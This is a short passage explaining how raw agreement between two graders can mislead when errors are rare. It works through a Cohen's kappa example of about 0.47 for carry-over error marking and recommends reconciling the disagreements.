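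Two graders should mark every answer independently, but the share of answers they agree on can be deceptive. Suppose that each marks 20 of the 400 answers as carry-over errors, and that only 10 of these are the same answers. They agree on 380 answers out of 400, or 95%. But because errors are rare, two graders who each picked 20 answers at random would agree on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

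κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. At 0.47, their agreement is too low for the 5% carry-over rate to be reliable. The graders should go through the 20 answers they disagreed about with someone who knows the period, correct the key where it was unclear, and mark a new set of answers.
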